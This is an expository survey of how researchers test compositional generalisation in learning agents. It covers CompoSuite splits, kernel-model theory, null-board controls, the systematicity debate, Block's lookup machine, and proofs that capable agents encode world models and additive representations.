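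Researchers can learn more from a test by breaking down the score by each task's distance from the training tasks. In CompoSuite's restricted sampling of pick and place, where the ordinary agent had practised only one pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 9% of attempts overall. It succeeded in 30% of attempts when the test task used the same arm as the practised one, but in only 3% with other arms. Sharing the object or the obstacle mattered less (14% against 8% for each). So what the agent had learned about picking and placing was mostly tied to one arm, even though it had practised other objectives with the other arms. In sequential robot tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly found more success on unseen combinations when more of their pairs had appeared in training.

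Many published tests hold out a combination but train agents on all its neighbours, meaning the combinations that differ from it in only one part. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk through a simulated room to a named target, such as a red sphere, among three other objects. The agents trained on 20 of the 25 pairings of five colours and five shapes. They reached the researchers' standard of success after about 67,000 episodes for the trained pairings and about 95,000 for the unseen ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to break down the instructions and recombine the parts. But the unseen pairings lie on a diagonal of the grid of colours and shapes, so the agents had practised all eight neighbours of each one, four with the same colour and four with the same shape.

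Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They first trained agents on single words, so that "blue" meant any blue object and "cube" meant a cube of any colour. These agents then needed only about 600 further episodes to reach the standard on trained pairings and 5,500 on unseen ones. The single-word training forced them to respond to colour and shape independently, as composition requires. However, this training took 168,000 episodes and also taught the agents to see and navigate. A comparison with agents that had practised navigating to unrelated objects would show how much of the later speed came from learning the concepts separately.

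### A learner that generalises only by similarity

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out mathematically how far similarity alone can take a learner. They studied kernel models, whose response to a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, K measures similarity, and the weights a are learned during training and can be positive or negative. These models approximate neural networks under some conditions, for example when the network is very wide and its internal representations barely change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

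Such a model's response to a new combination is provably a sum of values, one for each component and one for each partial combination that occurred in training. With two components there are no partial combinations, so the response to an unseen pair is a value for the first component plus a value for the second.

For example, suppose the learner must predict how far a robot should turn its wrist to grasp an object. It has seen three of the four cells in this grid.

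| | Box | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm A** | 3 | 5 |
| **Arm B** | 4 | ? |

If it explains the three cells entirely through values for arms and objects, the values must satisfy

arm A + box = 3
arm A + plate = 5
arm B + box = 4

Many sets of values do, but they all give the same answer for the missing cell: 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. This is right if the effects of arm and object add up. But suppose arm B has its wrist joint mounted the other way round, so that changing from the box to the plate lowers the number by 2 instead of raising it. The right answer is then 2. The arm and the object now interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, and an additive learner can't detect this from the three trained cells.

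With more than two components, the learner can handle interactions that it has seen. If training included the plate with arm B, though never with the wall, it can store a value for that pair and add it to the rest. The best CompoSuite scores come from training on 224 tasks, which include nearly every group of three components, so a similarity learner could in principle get the unseen tasks right unless the correct response depends on all four components jointly. The theory covers models that output a single number, not policies that control a robot over hundreds of steps, so it doesn't predict how well such a learner would actually do. But it does show that a random split with high coverage requires very little beyond similarity. Withholding every task that pairs a particular arm with a particular obstacle is a harder test, because the learner then has no value for that pair.

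### Two ways to fail on tasks within reach

A similarity learner can fail even when the right answer is a sum. One reason is a memorisation leak, Lippl and Stachenfeld's term for when, during training, the model credits part of a correct answer to the exact pair instead of to its two components. This does no harm on trained pairs, but an unseen pair has no learned value of its own, so that part of the answer is missing.

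They calculate the size of the loss for a task in which every component has a hidden number and the model must predict the sum of two of them. Training includes every pair in which at least one component comes from a small reference set. The model's answer for an unseen pair is then the true sum multiplied by

m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s)

where p is the number of components in the reference set and s is the share of the model's representation devoted to each single component. The rest represents the pair as a unit. If s = 0.5, each component has half, nothing is left for the pair, and m = 1, so the answers are exact. If s = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, and the model predicts 4 for a pair whose true sum is 6. With three reference components, it predicts about 5.1.

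A robot that turned its wrist only two thirds of the way would drop the plate, so its success rate would match that of an agent that had learned nothing about the task. Measuring the size of its movements would show a consistent shortfall, which suggests that the agent has the right structure but applies it too weakly. At the other extreme, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a very deep network with random weights represents only whole combinations, so a model that learns from its output becomes a lookup table.

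The other failure is a shortcut bias, in which the model relies on a feature that happens to predict most of the training answers. In an example adapted from one of their tasks, a robot sorts objects into a left or right bin. Each object's colour indicates a bin, and so does its shape. The robot should follow colour when a light is red and shape when it is green.

| Colour indicates | Shape indicates | Correct bin, red light | Correct bin, green light |
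|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | left |
| left | right | left | right |
| right | right | right | right |
| right | left (unseen) | right | left |

The components interact, but a similarity learner can still solve the task, because training includes each light with each colour and with each shape. The learner needs only to store values for those pairs. However, the simpler rule "left for red, right for green" is correct in four of the six trained cases, and a learner that uses this rule and memorises the other two cases gets both unseen cases wrong. Kernel models in this study scored either 100% or 0% on the unseen cases, depending on how strongly they represented the different kinds of combination.

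Real neural networks made similar errors. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained three types of image network on pairs of handwritten digits or photographs. In the addition task, the networks' predictions for unseen pairs rose in line with the true sums but were too small, and the shortfall generally shrank as the training set grew. In the task with a context signal, the networks did worse than chance when the whole fourth row was missing, and better than chance when only some of its combinations were. A score below chance suggests a systematic error, because an agent guessing at random would score around 50%.

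The theory does not describe neural networks exactly. Some simple deep networks generalised perfectly when the reference set contained the two most extreme values, although the formula predicts imperfect generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld also note that other ways of learning might not have the limits they found.

### A task that addition cannot solve

Transitive equivalence is a clear example of a task that a similarity learner cannot solve. Suppose six items fall into two groups (A, B, C and D, E, F), and the learner must judge whether two items belong together. Having learned that A goes with B and B with C, it should infer that A goes with C.

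A learner restricted to sums can't do this in general. Take four unseen pairs. A and C belong together, as do D and F, so these pairs need high scores. A and F don't, and nor do D and C, so these need low scores. But if every score is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, then

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. Two high scores can't have the same total as two low ones. Learning the trained pairs perfectly doesn't help, because the model does that with values for those exact pairs.

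Ordering tasks look similar, but a learner that only adds up a value for each item can solve them. If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, the learner can give each item a size and subtract one from the other, which is the same as adding a negative number. So a task that looks like a test of reasoning about relations may need only one number per item.

### What success on an additive task can show

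In the two-by-two grid, an answer of 6 rules out some explanations other than composition. A lookup table has no entry for the missing cell. Copying a neighbour gives 4 or 5, and an average of the trained cells can't exceed 5. To reach 6, a learner must in effect separate the arm's contribution from the object's.

The agent need not contain separate parts, though. An agent with one module for arms and another for objects reaches 6 by adding their outputs, but a kernel model behaves identically by weighting similarities to whole training examples, some of them negatively. Success on additive tasks therefore supports the claim that the agent behaves as if it were adding up parts, but it doesn't show whether the parts exist inside the agent or whether the agent could handle any other way of combining them.

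An agent that practised a fifth of the possible combinations and succeeded on the rest would look impressive, but it could have done so by addition alone. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents each combination as the sum of a part for each property, two training combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. On a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, for example, an additive rule has only 19 independent numbers to learn, and two combinations per value provide 20 equations. Those equations determine the other 80 cells as long as the training cells link all the rows and columns.

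The vision networks trained from scratch developed additive representations only when training included many different combinations. More images of the same combinations didn't help. Large pretrained models, including DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect.

The target-finding task that Lin and colleagues used is also easy for an additive learner. The agent could give each visible object one point for the right colour and one for the right shape, then walk to the object with the most points. If the target is a red sphere, it scores 2 and everything else scores at most 1. Success at the task therefore can't show that the agent does more than add up matching features.

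A more demanding test needs components that interact in a way an additive learner would get wrong. To be fair, it also needs training that reveals the interaction in other combinations. An agent that has seen only three cells of the wrist example cannot know that arm B's joint is reversed, so its failure would not be evidence about composition. Training could, for example, show that arm B reverses the change for several other pairs of objects. An agent that had learned a general rule for arm B could then apply it to the plate.

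### Grammar boards and null boards

Another approach is to build a second set of tasks with similar statistics but without the compositional rules. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tile game. The player sees a 7 × 7 board with one red tile showing and clicks on other tiles to reveal whether they are red or blue. The aim is to reveal all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. The player gets no task descriptor and has to infer the pattern from the tiles revealed so far.

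In the compositional version, a small grammar generated the boards by starting from one red tile and repeatedly applying a rule that extended a chain, a tree or a loop. A player who recognised a chain, for example, could keep clicking along the same line.

The researchers made the control boards, which they call null boards, by first training a network to predict each tile of a grammar board from the other 48. They then started with random boards and repeatedly redrew every tile, using the network's estimate of how likely it was to be red given the rest. After 20 rounds, the boards looked similar to the grammar boards but usually didn't follow the rules. The two sets did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue tiles, in how often neighbouring tiles matched, or in how often groups of three did.

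Separate recurrent-network agents trained for a million episodes on each type of board. Twenty-five people played each version, on 24 test boards and without prior training. People revealed fewer blue tiles on grammar boards than on null boards, whereas agents revealed more.

Psychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. It is more informative than a gap between people and agents, since it can't arise just because one group is better at the game or one set of boards is easier for everyone. The first agents did worse than people on both types of board. An agent with a convolutional layer, which makes patterns among nearby tiles easier to use, showed the crossed pattern more clearly, beating people on the null boards but losing to them on the grammar boards.

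Changes in performance during a game fit the same interpretation. On grammar boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, as they should if they first work out the rule and then follow it. The agents' rate fell in the second half. On null boards, the agents improved during a game and people didn't. People did better on null boards that fit the grammar by chance than on other null boards, whereas the agents did about equally well on both.

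Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned statistical patterns produced by the rules rather than the rules themselves. The agents still played reasonably well on new grammar boards, so a researcher using only an ordinary test on held-out boards could have wrongly concluded that they had compositional knowledge.

People came to the game with a lifetime's experience of lines, branches and loops, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that people starting from nothing would learn such rules from a million boards. They may also have recognised familiar shapes without composing anything. These objections affect the conclusion about the agents less, because it rests mainly on the agents' own scores for the two types of board.

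The boards may also not be fully matched. The two types showed no significant differences in three statistics, but they could differ in other ways, and the study doesn't calculate how well an ideal player could do on each. The null boards came from a neural network. If that network had learned the grammar perfectly, it could have rejected any tile that broke the rules, so the null boards partly reflect what it failed to learn. They may contain regularities that are easy for other neural networks to learn.

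The agents are also small by current standards, with 120 memory units. Kumar and colleagues say that other designs, such as those with attention, might learn the rules, and that a richer training environment might help even simple designs. The later XLand results give some reason to expect design to matter, since only networks that could access earlier steps adapted there. The 2020 result is best read as showing that good scores on held-out compositional tasks can have a statistical explanation, and less as a finding about what agents can do today.

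### Choices that separate reuse from interpolation

People don't always compose either. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman ran an experiment in 2021 on how people transfer knowledge between tasks. According to the summary in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025), most people tended to reuse solutions from earlier tasks, and a minority behaved as if they were interpolating between tasks.

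The 2025 study followed this up with 38 people, who played a game in a brain scanner. Each of four cities held a fixed collection of three kinds of gem, and on each trial the player saw the current prices and chose a city. The profit was the total value of that city's gems at those prices. The prices thus serve as a task descriptor and the numbers of each gem serve as features, as in the successor-feature methods described earlier.

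Players learned by trial and error what each city contained. During training, the prices always made one of two cities, A or B, the best choice. The test introduced four new sets of prices and gave no feedback, so it was a zero-shot test. The table gives the profit from each choice.

| Prices of the three gems | City A | City B | City C | City D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2, −1, −1** | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
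| **−1, 1, 1** | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| **1, −1, 1** | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| **1, 1, −1** | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

The best choice in the test is always C or D, which were poor choices in training. A player who combined the new prices with full knowledge of all four cities would switch to C or D, while one who only considered strategies that had worked before would choose the better of A and B.

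People chose A or B on 68.8% of test trials, and when they did, they picked the better of the two 92.9% of the time. They matched their old strategies to the new prices rather than simply repeating old habits, but they mostly didn't consider options that had earned little before.

Their scores alone would not have shown this. A player who always chose the best city would average 180 per trial, one who always chose the better of A and B would average 165, and one who chose at random would average about 77. People averaged 147, which looks like good generalisation to new tasks but is compatible with either strategy. The researchers could tell the strategies apart because they had designed prices for which the two strategies lead to different cities.

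Interpolation makes a different prediction from reuse, because a player who interpolates assumes that a city will pay about as well as it did when the prices were similar. The prices of the first two gems had opposite signs throughout training and in three of the four test tasks, but in the last test task both were 1. On that task, people split evenly between the choice predicted by reuse and the best city, and Hall-McMaster and colleagues found that a model of interpolation could produce this pattern. The brain scans fit reuse better, because in two regions they contained more evidence of the better old strategy than of the best city, and interpolation in its basic form does not favour old strategies.

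The researchers leave open that people used a mixture of the two. The experiment was designed to separate reuse from complete knowledge of the cities, not from interpolation. It also can't rule out that people calculated the value of every city but remembered C and D poorly. People who remembered C and D less accurately did choose A or B more often. Since the best city was worth only 10 to 20 more than the better old choice, people may also have seen little point in working out which it was.

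Even so, if people in the study often fell back on stored strategies despite a general ability to multiply and add, an agent that does the same on one test may still be able to compose on another. A high score on new combinations of familiar features may also come from choosing well among old behaviours rather than from composition.

### Comparing the controls

No single control removes every rival explanation. The table compares five of them.

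| Control | Rival it removes | What may still explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance from training**: withhold a task's neighbours, or every task that contains a given pair | copying or blending close neighbours | adding up values for each component |
| **Interacting components**: make the additive answer wrong | similarity learning that can only add | a shortcut that happens to fit, or similarities that the network has learned for itself |
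| **Matched null tasks**: keep the statistics and remove the rules | reliance on the matched statistics | statistics that the researchers did not match, or familiarity with the patterns |
| **Single exposure**: show a component in only one training task | blending several tasks that share the component | copying that one task, if the test task is close to it |
| **Altered descriptors**: change one component in the descriptor and examine the mistake | neglect of the descriptor, or retrieval of whole tasks | parts that the designers supplied, or blending in which each part of the descriptor adds its own effect |

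A test of composition works best when the test task is far from the training tasks and its parts interact. If the training tasks include close neighbours, the agent may have already seen the interaction, as in the sorting task with the light. An agent can still solve a distant task by adding up the effects of its parts if they don't interact. The altered descriptor test is easy to add because it needs no new training, but as with the CompoSuite agents, only the kind of mistake is informative.

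Researchers can also test the additive explanation. Lippl and Stachenfeld fitted their image networks' responses with a model that could only add up values for components and for partial combinations seen in training. It predicted the networks' responses to unseen combinations very well. A similar analysis of a robot policy could use its grip angle or its path around an obstacle. If the additive model predicted these closely, it would be enough to explain the agent's success. If the agent was right where the additive model was wrong, that would be much stronger evidence of composition than a success rate.

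Each of these controls can also make the test harder for an agent that does compose, so researchers need to check why an agent failed. They can give the same split to a learner known to be able to combine the parts, such as a modular network whose modules have each trained on many other combinations. If that learner also fails, the training set probably didn't contain enough information about the missing combination.

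## What success implies about an agent's internal structure: arguments and proofs

Behavioural controls can rule out rival explanations of an agent's success one at a time. A more ambitious approach is to argue, or even prove, that any agent that succeeds on such a wide range of tasks must have a particular kind of internal structure. The best-known such argument predates deep reinforcement learning and was originally about human minds.

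### The systematicity argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives a three-premise argument against connectionism, the view that psychologists can explain thought as the activity of networks of simple units, without structured symbols.

The first is that mental abilities come in related families. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and contrast it with memorising a phrase book. A person can learn any entry in a phrase book without the others, and so might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too. They would find it strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never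 learn the reverse.

The second premise is that structured representations would explain this. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of separate parts for John, loving and the girl, joined by a general rule, then anyone who can think it already has what they need to think that the girl loves John. The parts must also contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", because the words don't have their usual meanings there.

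The third premise is that no other explanation is as good. If every thought were a single item without parts, we would have no reason to expect someone who had one thought to have the other, just as learning the word "rabbit" doesn't teach anyone the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts have parts. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it could fail if someone found a good alternative.

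They also accept that a network could run a symbol-processing program, but argue that the symbols would then explain systematicity and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols is not an alternative to symbols. Connectionists built many models in response, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether these met the challenge.

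### Replies from Smolensky and Aizawa

The connectionist Paul Smolensky replied that networks can have structured representations, because a pattern of activity spread over many units can encode the structure. In a simplified version of his idea, a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and the girl by (3, 1). To represent one person loving another, it stores two lists of numbers, the lover's numbers plus the loved one's and the lover's numbers minus the loved one's.

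| Thought | Lover + loved | Lover − loved |
|---|---|---|
| **John loves the girl** | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| **The girl loves John** | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

None of these numbers represents John alone. But adding the two lists and halving the result always gives the lover, and subtracting the second list from the first and halving the result gives the person loved. The rest of the network can use the same operations for any two people, including pairs that were not in its training data.

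In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor described Smolensky's proposal as using lists of numbers to encode the tree structures of classical theories, and argued that it still didn't work. A common objection in this debate was that a sentence literally contains its words, whereas Smolensky's parts are only quantities that someone could calculate from the numbers. On this view, the parts needn't exist separately or have any effects of their own. Researchers can partly test whether they have effects in a trained network by changing the numbers and seeing whether the agent behaves as if one part had changed.

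The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that structured representations alone don't guarantee systematicity, which is a problem for classical theories as well as for networks. A mind could have representations of John, loving and the girl, but a rule that only allows John to be the lover. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because they also assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical class, so that either can fill either position, and that assumption needs its own explanation.

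The modular CompoSuite agent shows that this problem occurs in practice. It was built with a separate module for each task component, but the modules worked well in new combinations only after the agent had trained on most of the tasks.

### Applying the argument to an agent

Researchers have to test whether an agent's abilities come in families. Many real agents fall between memorising each combination separately and full systematicity, and the argument doesn't clearly establish what internal structure they have. An agent that succeeds on half of the unseen combinations might have separate parts for objects but not for arms, or parts that are only partly separate. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic even natural languages are.

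The claim that there is no good alternative explanation is also weaker for agents than it was for people in 1988, because a kernel model can succeed on additive tasks without separate parts. The argument is stronger for tasks whose components interact in ways that adding can't capture.

Even a perfect score on CompoSuite would not demonstrate the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. In their main example, the same words swap places. In CompoSuite, the Jaco is always the arm and the plate is always the object, so a list of four features identifies the task. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that such lists aren't enough for thought. The features "John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient" fit both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

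A robot test could require an agent to track which object plays which role. The agent might train on putting the box on the plate, the plate on the tray and the tray on the box, then be told to put the plate on the box. It would have moved the plate before and put something on the box before, but never both in the same task. An agent that ignored the roles would confuse this task with putting the box on the plate. Most tests on unseen combinations don't include such swaps, so an agent can pass them without representing which component plays which role.

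### Block's lookup machine

A machine could in principle behave well using only stored answers, which is another problem for inferring structure from success. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types but, in his view, has no intelligence. He offers it as a counterexample to the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is simply the capacity to reply in this way.

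People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who write out every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He extends the example to robots. If a robot's senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, programmers could in principle list the right movement for every sequence of them.

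Such a list would have more entries than the universe has particles. Block considers a conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. But a merely conceivable counterexample doesn't refute an inference from evidence, so sensible conversation could still be excellent evidence of intelligence if nobody can build the lookup machine.

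#### Whether a table could pass a held-out test

This defence doesn't work for CompoSuite, because a table of 256 routines would fit on an ordinary computer. Each routine would have to adjust its movements, since the positions of the object and the goal can vary. If a task had 20 measurements with ten possible values each, listing every situation would take 10²⁰ entries. But a routine could handle new positions by interpolation, so the agent could still store a separate routine for every task.

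The held-out test can rule out a lookup table for a different reason, which is that training never fills in the entries for the held-out tasks. Block's programmers consider every conversation in advance, but an agent trained on 224 tasks gets no rewards or examples from the other 32.

Success on held-out tasks is therefore evidence about whatever filled the missing entries, which may not be the agent being tested. For example, in the CompoSuite study that used artificial data, the separate policies trained on a diffusion model's output were close to a table. The diffusion model had already done the generalising, so the policies' success doesn't show that they had reusable parts. Similarly, a child who works out the times tables by repeated addition and then memorises them no longer uses addition to give the answers.

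People can also fill entries indirectly. Block gives the example of Jones, who seems to be a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that performance is misleading to the extent that it echoes someone else's intelligence. Designers who divide an agent into the right modules have already solved part of the problem, though they don't supply the agent's answers as the grandmasters supply Jones's moves.

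### A proof that capable agents encode a model of their environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof rather than an inference to the best explanation. It shows that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently wide range of goals, its choices alone are enough to approximate the transition rule P(s′|s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to next state s′. The paper calls this approximation a world model.

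The proofs assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

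#### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a robot's gripper is to hold a plate when it closes. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- start by closing the gripper, then make ten attempts at the grip, of which at most k succeed;
- start by opening the gripper, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

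The robot's first action shows which option it is pursuing. If the true probability of a successful grip is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| **6** | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| **7** | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| **8** | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect agent switches from the second option to the first when k reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives the correct estimate, 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because choosing the wrong option would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

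Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 (25 attempts) and at most about 0.011 at depth 5,001 (2,500 attempts). Making the goals a hundred times deeper therefore reduces the bound by a factor of ten. A poor agent can also be informative if its goals are deep enough, since with a failure rate of 0.9 the error at depth 5,001 is still at most about 0.032.

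The bound is useless for shallow goals. At depth 3, with a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.53, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, so an agent can meet the standard without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 using goals of depth 10 and 0.031 using goals of depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, deeper goals lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because these agents' own knowledge was inaccurate. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals. However, every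 agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model learn one.

#### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can behave perfectly without revealing how likely each outcome is. If one way of gripping succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent should choose the first, but it should do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%, because it only has to know which action is better. With longer sequences, it also has to compare different numbers of successes and failures, and those comparisons depend on the probabilities themselves.

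#### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This method could prove nothing from a weaker requirement, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything. Cifuentes's bound is somewhat looser. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.19 for 25 attempts and 0.013 for 2,500.

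Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The researcher can ask the agent to choose between several successes in a row and several failures in a row. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (0.34) to one failure (0.30), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, the researcher can infer that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

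The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it, because these goals have no time limit. The agent only needs knowledge for its first action, when it has to choose the likelier option. After that, it can move at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action by chance. It can achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has done so.

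The result depends on stating goals in terms of the real states. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a model, so its behaviour carries that information. The word "contain" suggests something stronger, such as a part of the network that stores the model and that the agent consults when it acts. They say clearly that they haven't proved this or shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

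A lookup table could satisfy the theorem as well as a network that contains a real model. The experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state (20 × 5 × 20), so with 25 attempts per goal, a table of about 50,000 first actions would cover every choice the method examines. The transition probabilities could be worked out from that table, even though its entries are all actions and the agent would never calculate a probability. The proof applies to such a table because it makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

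The theorem is still substantive, because it requires an agent to have enough information to predict what the environment will do. Richens and colleagues contrast it with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which shows only that a good controller, under strong assumptions, responds to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state. People often cite the 1970 theorem as proof of the stronger claim that anything that controls a system must model it.

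But even an explicit model that the agent uses need not be compositional, because the transition rule treats each state as a whole. "Jaco arm, plate, gripper at the rim" could be state 17 and "Jaco arm, dumbbell, gripper at the bar" state 18, with nothing to show that they share an arm. An agent could know every transition between these numbered states without having a component for the Jaco. The theorem is also not specific to unseen combinations, because an agent that had practised every goal would meet its conditions just as well as one that had generalised.

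What success implies also depends on what changes between tasks. This theorem varies the goals and keeps the environment the same, which is like changing the objective in CompoSuite rather than the arm. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Success with new arms could therefore imply more about an agent than success with new objectives, but the agent would have to handle a much wider range of changes than CompoSuite's four arms provide.

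### A proof about representations

Studying the representation inside a network is a more direct way to find components. A 2025 study by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh showed that if a vision model represents each combination as a sum of parts, it can generalise from a few training combinations. Conversely, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that generalises to every combination must represent each one as a sum of parts.

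In their setting, a fixed network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A separate linear readout for each concept, such as colour or shape, multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to decide which value the image shows. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility**: the readouts must be able to give every combination of answers.
- **Transferability**: after training on any allowed set of combinations, the readouts must be right on all combinations.
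- **Stability**: the readouts must give the same answers, with the same confidence, whichever allowed set they trained on.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each. For k concepts, it applies if the allowed training sets are all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. It also applies if each allowed set has only k + 1 combinations, consisting of a starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept. The readouts must learn by gradient descent on a standard classification loss.

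The representation of every combination must then be the sum of one part per concept. Changes in different concepts must also be perpendicular to each other, so the change from red to blue is at right angles to the change from cube to sphere. With two colours and two shapes, the four combinations therefore form the corners of a rectangle. If a red cube is at (0, 0), a blue cube at (4, 0) and a red sphere at (0, 3), then a blue sphere must be at (4, 3).

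Moving one corner shows why. On separable data, this kind of training finds the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. With the blue sphere at (4, 3), training on any three of the four corners puts the boundary between red and blue at 2 on the horizontal axis. If the blue sphere were at (6, 3) instead, training on the two red objects and the blue cube would still put the boundary at 2, but replacing the blue cube with the blue sphere would move it to 3. The readout's confidence about the same image would then depend on the training set, which violates stability. A slanted parallelogram fails for a similar reason, so the right angles are necessary too.

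The result gives some support to Smolensky, who argued in the older debate that patterns spread over many units can carry structure. Here, a particular structure of that kind is necessary. But the theorem covers only lists of features, without roles that can be swapped. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts doesn't capture which properties belong to which object or how objects relate in space.

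#### Evidence from vision models

Real models only partly have this structure. Several families of large vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, were tested on images that systematically varied features such as shape, size, colour and position. Sums of parts explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the models' representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline.

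The angle between two changes is scored on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Changes in different concepts were much closer to perpendicular in trained models, where they scored about 0.09 to 0.12, than in an untrained network, where they scored 0.32. Changes within one concept scored about 0.53 to 0.55.

Models whose representations were closer to a sum of parts also did better on unseen combinations. The researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. The relationship held on all three main datasets, but it doesn't show that additive structure caused the better scores, because more or better training could have improved both measures separately.

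The accuracy figures are also averages over individual concepts, so they don't measure how often a model gets the whole combination right. If a model identified each of six concepts correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 53% of the time. A robot that has to use the right arm movement, grip and path together needs high accuracy on the whole combination.

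#### Why the proof doesn't cover agents

The step from these models to acting agents is unproved, mainly because an agent has to choose an action rather than report the components, and the right action usually depends on several components jointly. An agent might choose well without ever developing a representation from which a linear readout could identify the arm separately from the object.

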